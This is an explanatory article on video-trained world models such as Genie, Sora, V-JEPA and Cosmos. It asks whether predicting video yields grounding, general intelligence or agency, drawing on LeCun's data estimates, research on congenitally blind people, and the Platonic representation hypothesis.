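# Whether AI models trained on video would gain general intelligence, agency or dangerous new capabilities

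## What a video-trained world model is

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, ideally in response to actions. In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed pairing a neural network that acts as a controller with a second network that predicts the controller's future inputs. In 2018 he and David Ha used a network of this kind to simulate the video game VizDoom, and trained an agent entirely inside the simulation. Since about 2024 several companies have trained far larger predictors on video, much of it from the internet. Some prominent researchers expect this training to give machines an understanding of the world that language models, which learn mainly from text, cannot reach, and a few of them think it is the route to human-level AI.

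It is an open question whether video prediction would lead to general intelligence, to systems with goals of their own, or to new means of doing great harm. Companies and investors are now betting a good deal of money on the first. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, left in November 2025 to found AMI Labs in Paris, which announced a $1.03 billion seed round the following March. He argues, roughly, that a small child has taken in more data through the eyes than a language model ever gets from text, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports him calling large language models a dead end. Louis Castricato, a computer scientist profiled in AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), came to feel similarly in his eighth year of studying them. In September 2026 the chipmaker AMD agreed to buy World Labs, the start-up of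 the computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li. *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) put the price at $8.2 billion.

These backers want different things from a world model. LeCun wants it to be the part of an agent that predicts the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. Google DeepMind mostly describes it as a place for agents to practise, and its *Genie 4* calls the ability to explore unlimited realistic environments "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). A training environment can be extremely useful without being intelligent, so the success of world models as training environments would not show that LeCun is right.

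### Three ways to learn from video

All these systems learn by prediction, as language models do. The developer hides part of a recording, runs a network to fill in the hidden part, measures the error and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce it. The recording supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label the data. Over millions of clips, this training favours internal structure that improves the predictions, and developers hope this structure will come to represent solidity, gravity and the persistence of objects that have gone out of view. The families differ in their inputs, their outputs and what counts as an error.

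A *video generator* produces a clip from a text prompt or a starting image. OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo are familiar examples, and most generators of this kind are diffusion models. In training, the developer takes a clip with its caption, compresses the clip into a smaller array of numbers and adds random noise of known strength. The network receives the noisy array, the noise level and the caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise. In the simplest version the error is the squared difference between the noise and the estimate:

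L = ‖ε − ε̂(xₖ, k, c)‖²

Here ε is the noise, xₖ the clip after noise of strength k is added, and c the caption. To make a new clip, the program starts from pure noise and removes the estimated noise in many small steps. A network can estimate the noise well only if its weights encode a lot about how real clips look and move. But the formula doesn't give the path of a falling cup more weight than the grain of the table beneath it, which matters for a dispute described below.

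An *interactive world model* generates video by predicting the next frames from the frames so far and the latest action of a user or agent. DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a scene that a person can walk around in, at 24 frames per second and 720p resolution, according to *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025). The first Genie, from February 2024, predicted tokens, which are entries from a fixed vocabulary of small visual pieces. Its error was calculated as in language models, by taking the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next.

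In use, the model has no recording to rely on, so each output becomes part of the next input. Researchers call this chain a rollout. A minute of play at 24 frames per second is a rollout of 1,440 frames, and small errors lead to later ones. Google DeepMind acknowledges that even in Genie 4, visual details and object permanence can drift, that the drift is more noticeable the longer a simulation runs, and that the model supports only a few minutes of continuous interaction.

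The simulator also does not pursue any outcome in the world it simulates. DeepMind placed SIMA, its game-playing agent, in Genie 3's worlds and gave the agent tasks. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind’s Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* quotes the company as saying that Genie 3 "is not aware of the agent's goal". Genie 3 only simulated the results of SIMA's actions.

A *latent-predictive model* never has to produce a picture. The best-known family is JEPA, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, and Meta's V-JEPA is its version for video. The developer masks large blocks of a clip. An encoder network turns the visible remainder into vectors, lists of numbers that summarise the content. A predictor receives those vectors together with the positions of the missing blocks, and outputs vectors for what is missing. Meanwhile a slowly updated copy of the encoder processes the whole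 clip and supplies the target vectors, and the error is the average absolute difference between the prediction and the target:

L = | ẑ − z |

The training error compares vectors rather than pixels, so the encoder can leave out unpredictable details such as the flutter of leaves, whereas a generator has to draw leaves of some kind. However, an encoder that returned the same vector for every clip would bring the error to zero and learn nothing. The slowly updated copy of the encoder helps prevent this collapse. LeWorldModel, a JEPA from March 2026, uses a second term in the loss instead.

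### Why the action matters

Leaving aside whether the output is a picture or a vector, there are two different things that a predictor can learn. Write xₜ for the frame at time t and aₜ for the action that someone takes then. A model trained on plain video learns

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

the probability of each possible next frame, given the frames so far. An action-conditioned model learns

p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, aₜ)

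which is the same thing with the action as a further input. (A diffusion generator denoises a whole clip at once instead of going frame by frame, but given some opening frames it answers the same kind of question as the plain predictor.)

Suppose a cup is sliding off a table and a hand rests nearby. Suppose too that in the training clips people catch the cup nine times in ten. The plain predictor, if it has learned its data perfectly, puts 90% on frames in which the cup ends up in the hand. Now put a robot where the person was. It needs to know what happens if it keeps still, and the answer is that the cup hits the floor. The plain predictor has no input for "keep still". Its 90% is a blend of two facts, how cups fall and how often people reach for them:

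p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ) = Σₐ p(a | x₁, …, xₜ) · p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ, a)

The action-conditioned model distinguishes the two. It predicts a broken cup when a is "keep still" and a catch when a is "reach". Planning with a world model consists of comparing such predictions.

A text prompt is a partial substitute. PAN 2, an open-source model from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, takes an opening scene and a written description of an action and returns a video of what may happen next, according to WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026). But ordinary captions tend to describe outcomes along with actions. A generator prompted with "a hand catches the cup" will draw a catch no matter how badly the hand is placed, so the clip doesn't show whether reaching would have worked.

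Even when videos come with action labels, a model trained on them may mispredict what an action would do. People reach for a light plastic cup and leave a mug of boiling water alone, and the video may not show which one is there. A model trained on such clips will overestimate how well a robot that reaches for everything would do. In *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), Randall Balestriero, LeCun and Kerda Varaku give two conditions under which a predictor trained on squared error learns the average result of *imposing* an action. The choice of action must carry no information about the outcome beyond what is already in the model's input, and the data must cover every action one wants to ask about, in every situation. A robot that moves at random while it collects data can come close to meeting these conditions, but there is no particular reason to expect home videos to meet them.

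The same paper separates this from a harder question. Suppose a boat picks a heading, an unseen current pushes it, and it misses its mark. Where would it have ended up on another heading *in that same current*? The paper proves that a world model trained only on what actually happened cannot answer this by itself, whatever its size or data. For example, let U be a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose one action always yields U. In one possible world, a second action also yields U, while in another it yields 1 − U. The second action's results are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both worlds, so no number of records can distinguish them. But if one action produced 0.9, the other would have produced 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second.

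Their remedy is to add an assumption about physics. If the action and the disturbance push on the system as separate forces, then over a short enough time changing the action shifts the outcome by nearly the same amount whatever the disturbance was. So one can take the observed outcome and add the difference between two ordinary predictions:

ẑₜ₊₁(a′) = zₜ₊₁ + μ(zₜ, a′) − μ(zₜ, aₜ)

where μ is the model's prediction, aₜ the action taken and a′ the alternative. On four simulated systems this raised the share of variance explained in the true counterfactual outcome from 38–46% to 86–96%, with no retraining. It fails where the assumption fails, for example at sudden contacts, or with a worn motor that delivers only a fraction of each command. The result is also a preprint, as Infobae's *Más allá de ChatGPT* (2026) points out, and the tests used simulators and ready-made image encoders, so they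 say little about what internet video teaches. The impossibility proof is the part that carries over. It also gives some reason for care with promotional language: the abstract of NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* has users "model counterfactuals" by typing new events into a running scene, which in this vocabulary is an intervention. *WhatIf* (2026), a proposal for robot manipulation, makes a related complaint, that conventional world models predict what usually follows an action but need not discover why.

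### Actions from video that has none

Internet video comes without a record of people's actions, such as the buttons a player pressed or the forces in a cook's wrist. The first Genie handled this by inferring *latent actions*, which are invented action codes, from the frames alone. DeepMind trained it on about 30,000 hours of two-dimensional platform games, filtered from more than 200,000 hours of internet video.

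One network receives both the frames up to time t and the next frame, and summarises the change between them as one of eight codes. A second network receives only the past frames and the code, and reconstructs the next frame. Eight codes amount to three bits, far too little to encode the whole picture. The reconstruction therefore improves most when the code carries the information that matters most to the next frame and can't be predicted from the past ones. In a platform game, that is usually what the player did, such as moving left, jumping or standing still. The developers then train the main predictor with these codes in place of aₜ. At play time they discard the first network, and the user supplies the code instead. No code is labelled "jump" during training, so the user has to learn what each one does by trying it.

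This is the main reason to think passive video could teach a model about action, and it works well in platform games because one character makes most of the unpredictable movements. In ordinary footage, such as the clip of the cup, the next frame also depends on camera shake or a person walking in, and the training objective does not distinguish those from the hand's movement. A latent action is therefore only a code for unexplained change, and turning it into a robot's motor command still takes some recordings in which the commands are known. Meta took a more direct approach with V-JEPA 2, training it first on plain video and then training an additional predictor on robot recordings that included the arm's movements.

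### How much of it is video

"Video-trained" is a matter of degree. Generators learn from captions as well as video, so language shapes them from the start. Google DeepMind says Genie 4 also builds on Gemini, the company's family of general-purpose models, with Gemini Omni anchoring the look and behaviour of a scene and other Gemini models supplying the "complex reasoning" that helps keep it coherent. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* describes the language model as a director that plans steps and checks frames. In one robotics demonstration, Gemini 4 Argon wrote a multi-step plan and passed it to Genie 4 as captions while the simulation ran.

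Frontier language models are now multimodal too, meaning their training includes images and often audio or video. Nvidia's Cosmos 3, from June 2026, handles text, images, video, audio and action sequences in one family of models. Generators and latent-predictive models also overlap, since PAN 2 predicts changes in an internal representation and then reconstructs video from it.

If Genie 4 gets a chain of causes right, that ability may come from video or from the text Gemini was trained on, which makes it harder to tell what video alone teaches. The cleanest tests come from models like V-JEPA, whose initial training uses no text, but other systems have more impressive demonstrations.

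### Whether a video generator is a world model at all

OpenAI presented the first Sora in February 2024 as a step towards simulating the world, and later described Sora 2 the same way. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) says that simple behaviours such as object permanence emerged as the company scaled up training, and that such systems will be critical for AI that deeply understands the physical world.

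LeCun objected in posts on X that same month, arguing that realistic clips do not show understanding, because a generator succeeds if it produces any one of a vast number of plausible videos. A model meant for decisions has to cover what could follow from a particular action in a particular scene. There are far fewer of these outcomes, but covering them is harder. He added that generating them in pixels would be pointless even if it worked, since most of the detail is irrelevant to anything an agent might do, and that it is better to predict an abstract representation, as JEPA does.

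The argument about plausibility seems right about Sora. It is weaker for Genie, which has to respond to each action as it comes. The argument about pixels is really about how much computing they take, and the record there is mixed. Pixel prediction has improved quickly, from two-dimensional scenes at one frame per second in the first Genie to Genie 3's real-time worlds eighteen months later. But when Google opened Genie 3 to subscribers, it capped each exploration at 60 seconds, largely because of the computing required, and a robot that has to compare many possible moves before making one would need far more computing. Predicting representations instead of pixels doesn't answer the causal worry either, because LeCun's own proof with Balestriero and Varaku also applies to JEPAs.

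Yue, Huang and colleagues (2025) make the best-developed case for the other side in *Simulating the Visual World with Artificial Intelligence*, a survey written partly by members of the Kling team at Kuaishou, which makes a commercial video generator. They describe a generator as an implicit world model, which updates a hidden state, combined with a renderer, which turns that state into frames. In their notation Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, Iₜ) and Vₜ₊₁ = R(Sₜ₊₁), where S is the state, I the input and V the video. They also admit that in practice the state is implicit and the generator runs as a single mapping from inputs to frames. The decomposition is therefore a way to describe a generator, and doesn't show that a given network contains anything corresponding to F. On their scale of progress, plain generators achieve only a "superficial" simulation of reality, and flexible interaction arrives with the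 next generation.

Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrow usage in reinforcement learning, where a world model is a learned transition function together with a predictor of reward, and a broad one, where it is a general-purpose simulator that supports counterfactual and causal reasoning. Taken literally, the narrow usage excludes Sora, Genie and V-JEPA, because none of them predicts reward, and no system has been shown to meet the broad one. Apart from the definition, there are two more tractable questions: whether a system takes actions as input, and whether its predictions stay accurate for actions that the people in its training data would not have chosen.

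### Who is building what in late 2026

Genie 4, which DeepMind announced on 27 October 2026, is the strongest candidate for leading interactive model. That assessment rests mostly on DeepMind's own account, and only a small group of testers has had access so far. Genie 4 adds sound and lets users rewrite a scene while it runs. According to The Indian Express, its worlds stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice Genie 3's limit. Its rivals include Runway's GWM Worlds 2 and two open-weight models, Cosmos 3 and PAN 2, which was released on 11 November. Among video generators, DeepMind still offers Veo, and Kling competes with it. OpenAI withdrew Sora on 26 April 2026, but The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* has since reported plans to bring it back. V-JEPA 2 is still the reference point for latent prediction. AMI Labs intends to take that approach further but does not expect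 a saleable product for about five years. AMD now owns World Labs, whose product Marble builds three-dimensional scenes. The deal closed on 13 November, according to ABC Money's *AMD Closes $8.2bn World Labs Deal, Hires Fei-Fei Li* (2026).

OpenAI has moved in the opposite direction. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, reports that at the start of 2026 the company's researchers assumed the best way into robotics was to build on models such as Sora. By November OpenAI had broken up its separate robotics team and moved the staff to groups working on general models. A spokesperson's explanation was that GPT-6 Astra and its siblings had proved directly usable for controlling robots. This is only limited evidence that language-centred models can cope with the physical world, because it relies on the company's own account and OpenAI was also cutting side projects under heavy losses.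 GPT-6 Astra also works with images as well as text, so its success would not show that text alone is enough.

### The five claims

The argument that video training would lead to human-level AI, and that such AI would be dangerous, requires more than one step. People who accept one of the following claims often write as though it implied the others.

1. Video carries information about the world that text lacks, or that text carries only thinly.
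2. Training a network to predict video extracts that information, and does not merely teach the network to produce convincing surfaces.
3. What the network learns is general: it helps with unfamiliar and abstract problems as well as with moving objects.
4. A sufficiently good predictor becomes an agent with goals, either by itself or once developers attach the parts that choose actions. (In LeCun's design the goals come from separate cost modules.)
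5. All this adds to catastrophic risk, the risk of mass death or permanent loss of human control, beyond what language models already pose.

The fifth does not depend on all of the others. Even a predictor with no general intelligence or goals could make a dangerous machine more capable if someone built it into one.

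## What video teaches that text does not

A word is *grounded* for someone when they connect it to the thing it names through perception or action, and not only through other words. Anyone who has squeezed a lemon has grounded "lemon". Someone who looks up a word in a dictionary written entirely in a language they don't understand finds only more words they don't understand. The online essay *LLMs are stuck in Plato’s cave* opens with a similar situation, in which its author tries to decipher a leaflet at a Buddhist temple in Korea, knowing the alphabet but not the language.

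A model trained only on text is ungrounded by definition, but it won't necessarily get any particular question wrong. Anyone arguing for video has to show that the lack of grounding impairs the model in some way. That argument has four premises.

1. Text is a thin description of reality. A page about a kitchen omits nearly everything that a glance at the kitchen would supply.
2. Some knowledge never got written down, often because everybody already has it. Few people have had reason to describe how a dropped towel folds as it lands.
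3. Video records much of this knowledge.
4. A model needs this knowledge in order to understand the world.

If all four are true, a text-only model cannot understand the world at any size, while a model trained on video might. Nearly everyone agrees that text leaves a lot out, but they disagree about how much of the missing information matters. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) traces the opposing view to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. On this view, the part of the world that is relevant to humans is reflected in language, so text may make other kinds of data redundant.

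### A four-year-old against the internet

LeCun supports the argument with a piece of arithmetic. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July 2026 he put all the text on the internet at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 terabytes, which would take a person about 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old, he said, has taken in about the same amount through vision alone, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. The inputs appear in an interview clip reported by a Chinese technology site, in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

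Text: 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

Child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes per second ≈ 115 terabytes

The estimate of waking hours is reasonable, at about eleven a day for four years, but the other inputs have changed. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, LeCun used 20 megabytes per second for the child and 20 terabytes for the text, which gave the child fifty times as much data. He now uses a tenth of that visual rate, and training sets have grown, so the current calculation supports only the claim that the two amounts are roughly equal.

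A bigger problem is that the number of bytes in a video is a poor measure of how much there is to learn from it, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Uncompressed colour video at 720p and 24 frames per second, the format of Genie 3, takes 1,280 × 720 × 3 × 24 bytes, or about 66 megabytes, per second. At that rate, the 16,000 hours for the child's four years would fill 3,800 terabytes. A streaming service sends a similar picture at about 2.5 megabits (0.3 megabytes) per second, roughly a two-hundredth of the raw rate, because the compression program stores a full frame only occasionally and otherwise stores the changes. Compressed this way, the same 16,000 hours would take 18 terabytes.

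Text compresses too, though less. Ordinary compression programs shrink English to between a quarter and a third of its size, which brings LeCun's 60 to 90 terabytes down to between 15 and 30. So after compression, the child's data and the internet's text are again about equal in size.

LeCun's figure of 2 megabytes per second, however, describes the optic nerve, which carries a signal the retina has already partly compressed. More than a hundred million light-sensitive cells feed about a million nerve fibres in each eye. Dividing his 115 terabytes by two hundred would therefore be a mistake. Estimates of what the nerves carry run from about 1 to 10 megabits per second. Over 16,000 hours that gives 7 to 72 terabytes, so the child receives somewhere between a tenth as much data as the text and an equal amount.

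Even these figures include a good deal that nobody would want a model to learn, since a compressed video still uses many of its bits for carpet and leaves. If someone instead wrote one 100-byte sentence about every second of the child's waking life, the whole record would take less than 6 gigabytes, under a ten-thousandth of the size of the text. That surely understates what the child learned from looking, since a sentence omits most of a scene's visual detail. But no figure between 6 gigabytes and 115 terabytes is obviously right, because the answer depends on which details matter. LeCun has little basis for counting every byte, since he wants JEPA to ignore most visual detail.

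Redundant video can still be useful for this kind of training. Data with no redundancy is random noise, and a network can learn nothing from it. Successive frames look alike largely because objects persist and move smoothly, which is worth learning. According to The Next Web, LeCun grants that the child's data is redundant but maintains that it is dense with information about how the world works.

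The volume argument can also be made without mentioning children. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, the developers of Sora accept that video holds less intelligence per bit than text, but say that the total supply is vastly larger and won't run out soon. This version doesn't rely on guesses about biology, so it is the better argument for a company deciding what to train on. It still requires an estimate of how many pages of text an hour of video is worth, which a count of bytes cannot provide.

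### Mary, the octopus and people born blind

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned there every physical fact about colour vision. One day she leaves and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson held that she learns something new, namely what it is like to see red, and concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts. (He later gave up the conclusion.)

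Mary's case does not support the fourth premise. By stipulation, she could already predict anything physical about the tomato, including how other people and her own brain would respond to it. If Jackson was right, she gains an experience, but the story gives no reason to think it would help her predict or plan better. David Lewis replied that she gains no new fact, only abilities, such as recognising and imagining red. On his reading, a text-only system does lack something useful, although a camera and a little practice might supply it. A real language model is also not in Mary's position, because nobody has written down every physical fact. Her case assumes away the second premise, which is the one that needs testing.

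Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on linguistic form cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them. In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages well enough to cut the line and impersonate one of the speakers. It can handle small talk, and when the other speaker describes building a catapult for coconuts, it can reply with praise without being found out. But when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

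The argument contains two claims. The first, about behaviour, has not held up for questions like the one about the bear. Bender and Koller tried a similar prompt on GPT-2, an early language model, and got nonsense, but current language models give sensible advice. This is probably because the internet contains a lot about bears and sticks, while the islanders' chat contained very little, so the octopus example mostly illustrates a shortage of data. These results don't refute the second claim, that form alone never yields meaning, but that claim follows closely from the definition of meaning and doesn't predict which tasks a model will fail.

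It is also unclear whether video would teach the octopus what the words mean. A camera on the beach would show it coconuts and a bear, but the footage would not connect them with the words in the cable unless somebody talked about what was in view. Similarly, V-JEPA's initial training uses no text, so whatever the model learns about bears at that stage, it does not learn to connect them with a word.

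People born blind are better evidence than either thought experiment because they are real cases. A congenitally blind four-year-old has received none of LeCun's 115 terabytes, yet can grow up to reason and solve problems as generally as anyone else. So sight is not necessary for general intelligence. But this doesn't show that text would be enough, because blind children still handle objects, move around rooms and hear things break. In some respects they have more contact with the world than a model trained passively on video.

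Work by the cognitive neuroscientist Marina Bedny is more relevant to the question because it concerns knowledge that touch can hardly provide. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Bedny asked 20 congenitally blind adults and two groups of sighted adults to order animals by size and height, and to sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted participants agreed substantially, but not perfectly, on everything except colour.

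Blind people did worst on colour, even though sighted people found it the easiest property to put into words. The pattern of their answers suggests that they inferred appearance from what sort of creature an animal is and where it lives, rather than mainly remembering remarks such as "elephants are grey". They gave bats, for instance, the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. In a 2021 study Kim, Bedny and two colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to call a banana yellow. But both groups judged two bananas more likely to share a colour than two cars, and explained why in similar ways.

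The second premise therefore needs a qualification. People can work out much that nobody wrote down from what others did write or say, as long as it is connected to other facts. They have to see or be told arbitrary details, such as the colour of a particular animal. Bedny's participants made inferences of this kind, but they had bodies and a lifetime of touching things, so their results don't establish whether a language model does the same.

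### Perception learned from text

Language models pick up some perceptual structure from text alone. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the distances between colour terms inside language models resemble the distances people perceive between the colours. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reproduced this result. It also mapped colours using only how often they occur near each other in images, and that map roughly matches the one from text. Presumably orange sits near red in the text map because people write similar things about the two colours.

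Huh and colleagues also describe an experiment by Pratyusha Sharma and others that tests spatial knowledge more directly. The researchers asked language models to write code that draws pictures. They then trained a vision network only on these drawings, whose visual structure had all passed through text, and it learned visual representations good enough to be useful on real images.

Qihui Xu and colleagues (2025) compared human ratings of about 4,400 concepts with ratings from large language models. The models matched people well on features that have little to do with the senses, less well on sensory features, and worst on motor features, which concern moving one's body. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual features. This is good evidence for a modest form of the argument's second premise. It is less encouraging for the third, because the widest gap was in motor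 features, and video doesn't record the forces involved in movement.

### Whether image and text models converge

If text already contains so much information about perception, models trained on images and models trained on text might learn similar representations. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al.) proposes that they converge because images and sentences both reflect the same reality. It argues that as networks grow and learn more tasks, fewer internal representations will work for all of those tasks, so models trained on either kind of data will approach a shared statistical model of that reality.

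The mathematical part of the argument describes an idealised world made of discrete events. Each event produces exactly one image and exactly one sentence, and no two events share either. For a certain family of learners, which train by telling pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs that did not, the similarity that a trained network assigns to two observations a and b is

similarity(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ] + constant

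where P(a, b) is the probability of finding the two close together. The fraction compares this with what chance would give. Since images, sentences and events match one to one, their probabilities are the same, so a network that sees only images and a network that reads only sentences arrive at the same table of similarities.

To measure how far real models have come, the researchers took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each item they listed the k nearest neighbours of the picture inside a vision model and the k nearest neighbours of the caption inside a language model, and computed the overlap:

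score = (number of items on both lists) / k

averaged over all items. Stronger language models scored higher, but the best scores reached only about 0.16 out of 1. Huh and colleagues leave it open whether this is strong agreement plus noise or weak agreement. They also acknowledge that real images and sentences don't match one to one. No sentence conveys all of a solar eclipse, and no picture says "I believe in the freedom of speech". In such cases they expect agreement to rise only as far as the shared information allows.

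If the hypothesis were fully true, models could learn anything video teaches from other kinds of data. Huh and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of adding a second kind of data might be efficiency, with pixels substituting for words at some rate. They compare this to blind children who gain sight, who cannot immediately match the shapes they see to shapes they know by touch but quickly learn to do so. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) recounts a roughly similar result in machines from 2022, in which researchers froze a vision model and a language model, trained a single linear projection between them, and got a system that could caption pictures and answer questions about them.

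The best later test goes against the strong form of the hypothesis. Koepke and colleagues noticed that the original comparison used only 1,024 image–caption pairs. In a collection that small, the nearest neighbour of a car picture may be almost any other car, and the captions will agree because there are few alternatives. In a large collection, the vision model can match the car to one at the same angle while the language model matches the caption to one about the same make, so the two models can reasonably pick different neighbours.

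When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the ten-neighbour score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Exact matches are hard to find among so many items, but pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between vision and language held steady only when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, to one item in a hundred, a measure of similarity in broad categories. A smaller experiment with a video model and 100,000 clips showed the same pattern.

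Caption length does not fully explain the difference between vision and language models. Koepke and colleagues tried captions of up to 500 words, and the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250. On a measure that ranks all the distances between items, agreement between vision and language models was only 51–58% of that found between vision models. So the two kinds of model group items into much the same categories but arrange the items within each category differently. This favours the view that images contain structure that even detailed text doesn't convey, but it does not yet show that a model needs that structure to think well.

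A November 2026 experiment is more favorable to the hypothesis. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) tested whether models also *use* their representations in similar ways. For each word, they computed the direction in a language model's internal state that most increases the model's tendency to output that word. They did the same for the categories of 19 image classifiers that had never trained on text. They then used about 580 category names to fit one rotation between the two sets of directions, and tested it on 120 others.

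The transfer worked both ways. Adding a language model's rotated direction for an unfamiliar category to a classifier's internal state multiplied the odds of that category by about twenty. On a logarithmic scale, that was only 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction. The figure for transfer from classifier to language model was 20%. About two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories, so the borrowed direction for one breed of dog would mostly represent dogs in general.

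These classifiers saw no text, but they learned from a thousand categories that people had chosen and named, so some language entered their training indirectly. Murphy and Brostow found that vision models trained without such labels resembled language models in their internal activity but did not use that activity in the same way. The same may be true of video models such as V-JEPA, whose initial training also uses no labels.

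The theory is also unsettled. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) set out to prove a version of the hypothesis for JEPAs, LeCun's favoured architecture. Murphy and Brostow cite the paper as showing that JEPAs trained on paired views recover the underlying variables up to a rotation, so two such models would differ only in orientation, like maps of the same country with north at different edges. A reply published the following month is titled *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026).

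Even where models converge, they may not have converged on reality. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and found that their representations agreed mostly in the early processing of the input. The agreement was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. The paper attributes the similarity to shared data and architecture. It compared only language models, so its result is not direct evidence about vision, but it is a reason not to infer competence from similarity.

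### Text as a record of thought

Sergey Levine, who works on robot learning at Berkeley, proposes in *Language Models in Plato's Cave* (2025) that text has an advantage over perception. Humans observed the world, formed concepts, worked out how to reason with them, and then wrote down the results. A network that predicts their writing can copy some of those results without repeating the learning that produced them. Levine calls this an "incredibly indirect process for scanning human brains". Some people infer from a language model's mind-like abilities that its simple training method must resemble the way the mind learns, but Levine's explanation doesn't require that resemblance.

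Video contains little or no record of people's reasoning. Reproducing a writer's reasoning helps a model predict the next line of a proof, while predicting the next frame of a film of the same writer at a desk calls for learning how hands and pencils move. Levine thinks this is why video prediction has not given the same results as next-word prediction. A video model has to discover the reasoning that a language model finds already written in its training text.

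In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun recalls that he had worked on video prediction for at least ten years before the same idea succeeded with text, because he believed that "if we can do video, we can do everything". He was surprised that simple prediction worked so well for language, and he says that learning from video has proved much harder.

LeCun has a different explanation. A vocabulary is finite, so a network can give every possible next word a probability, but nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame. If that is the only problem, latent-predictive models should largely solve it, since they don't predict frames. If Levine is right, such models may come to predict physical events very well and still lag far behind language models at reasoning. Both explanations may be partly true.

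Levine's contrast is also sharper for silent video than for video in general. A recorded lecture contains the lecturer's argument, and a cook who talks while cooking explains why the pan has to be hot. A model that learns from the soundtrack has access to human thought much as a language model does, but the reasoning it learns comes more from the speech than from the pictures.

His argument does not imply that text is enough either. A network can copy from text only what people managed to express in it, and someone who ties a knot by feel can put very little of that skill into words. Language models also no longer rely on imitation alone. As LeCun tells Manyika, developers can have a model produce many programs or proofs, run or check them, and reward the ones that work. This gives the model a source of correction beyond human writing, at least where a computer can check the answer.

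### Why adding modalities may not be enough

A natural compromise is to train on text for reasoning and on video for what text leaves out. Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral candidate at Brown University, argues against this in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025). He thinks joining models of separate modalities (kinds of data, such as text and images) is "sure to fail in the near term" as a way to reach human-level AI.

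Researchers trained a network on the move lists of Othello games and found that they could read the state of the board from its internal activity, which many people took as proof that predicting symbols produces a world model. Spiegel replies that Othello is a special case because a list of moves fully determines the board, whereas no description fully determines the physical world. Sweeping a floor, for example, can't be done with pen and paper the way a game of Othello can. Later analysis also suggested that the network relied on a collection of shortcuts, such as treating a square as empty if its name had not appeared before another square's, a rule that doesn't hold in every game.

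Spiegel suspects that language models handle meaning in a similar way. A person knows that a fridge can't be in an apple because a fridge is bigger. A system that has never perceived either could reach the same conclusion with a special rule of grammar that allows apples in fridges but not fridges in apples. With enough text, it could learn a vast number of such rules. This conjecture is difficult to test, because a rich enough set of rules about what fits into what starts to look like knowledge of size. The drawing experiment described above is some evidence against it, since rules about word order alone would be an odd basis for usable pictures.

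Spiegel has three main objections to multimodal models. First, developers usually translate each kind of data into a common internal space, but a picture can have captions at many levels of detail, and an instruction can be carried out with many different movements. Representing each meaning as a single shared point therefore leaves a lot out, and separate decoders may fill in the missing details inconsistently. Second, the division of experience into "images", "text" and "actions" reflects the files that engineers happen to have, while people read, look and move with overlapping faculties. Third, the training data contains concepts that humans have already formed. A model can learn to reproduce them without learning to form new ones, an ability Spiegel regards as a basic part of general intelligence.

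The first objection has since gained some support, as Koepke and colleagues found agreement at a coarse level but not in fine detail. The last resembles Levine's point, and it applies less to raw video than to text, because a film of a river is not already divided into concepts. The objection about files is the weakest as a prediction, because Cosmos 3 already combines all three and nothing prevents developers from merging the remaining parts further.

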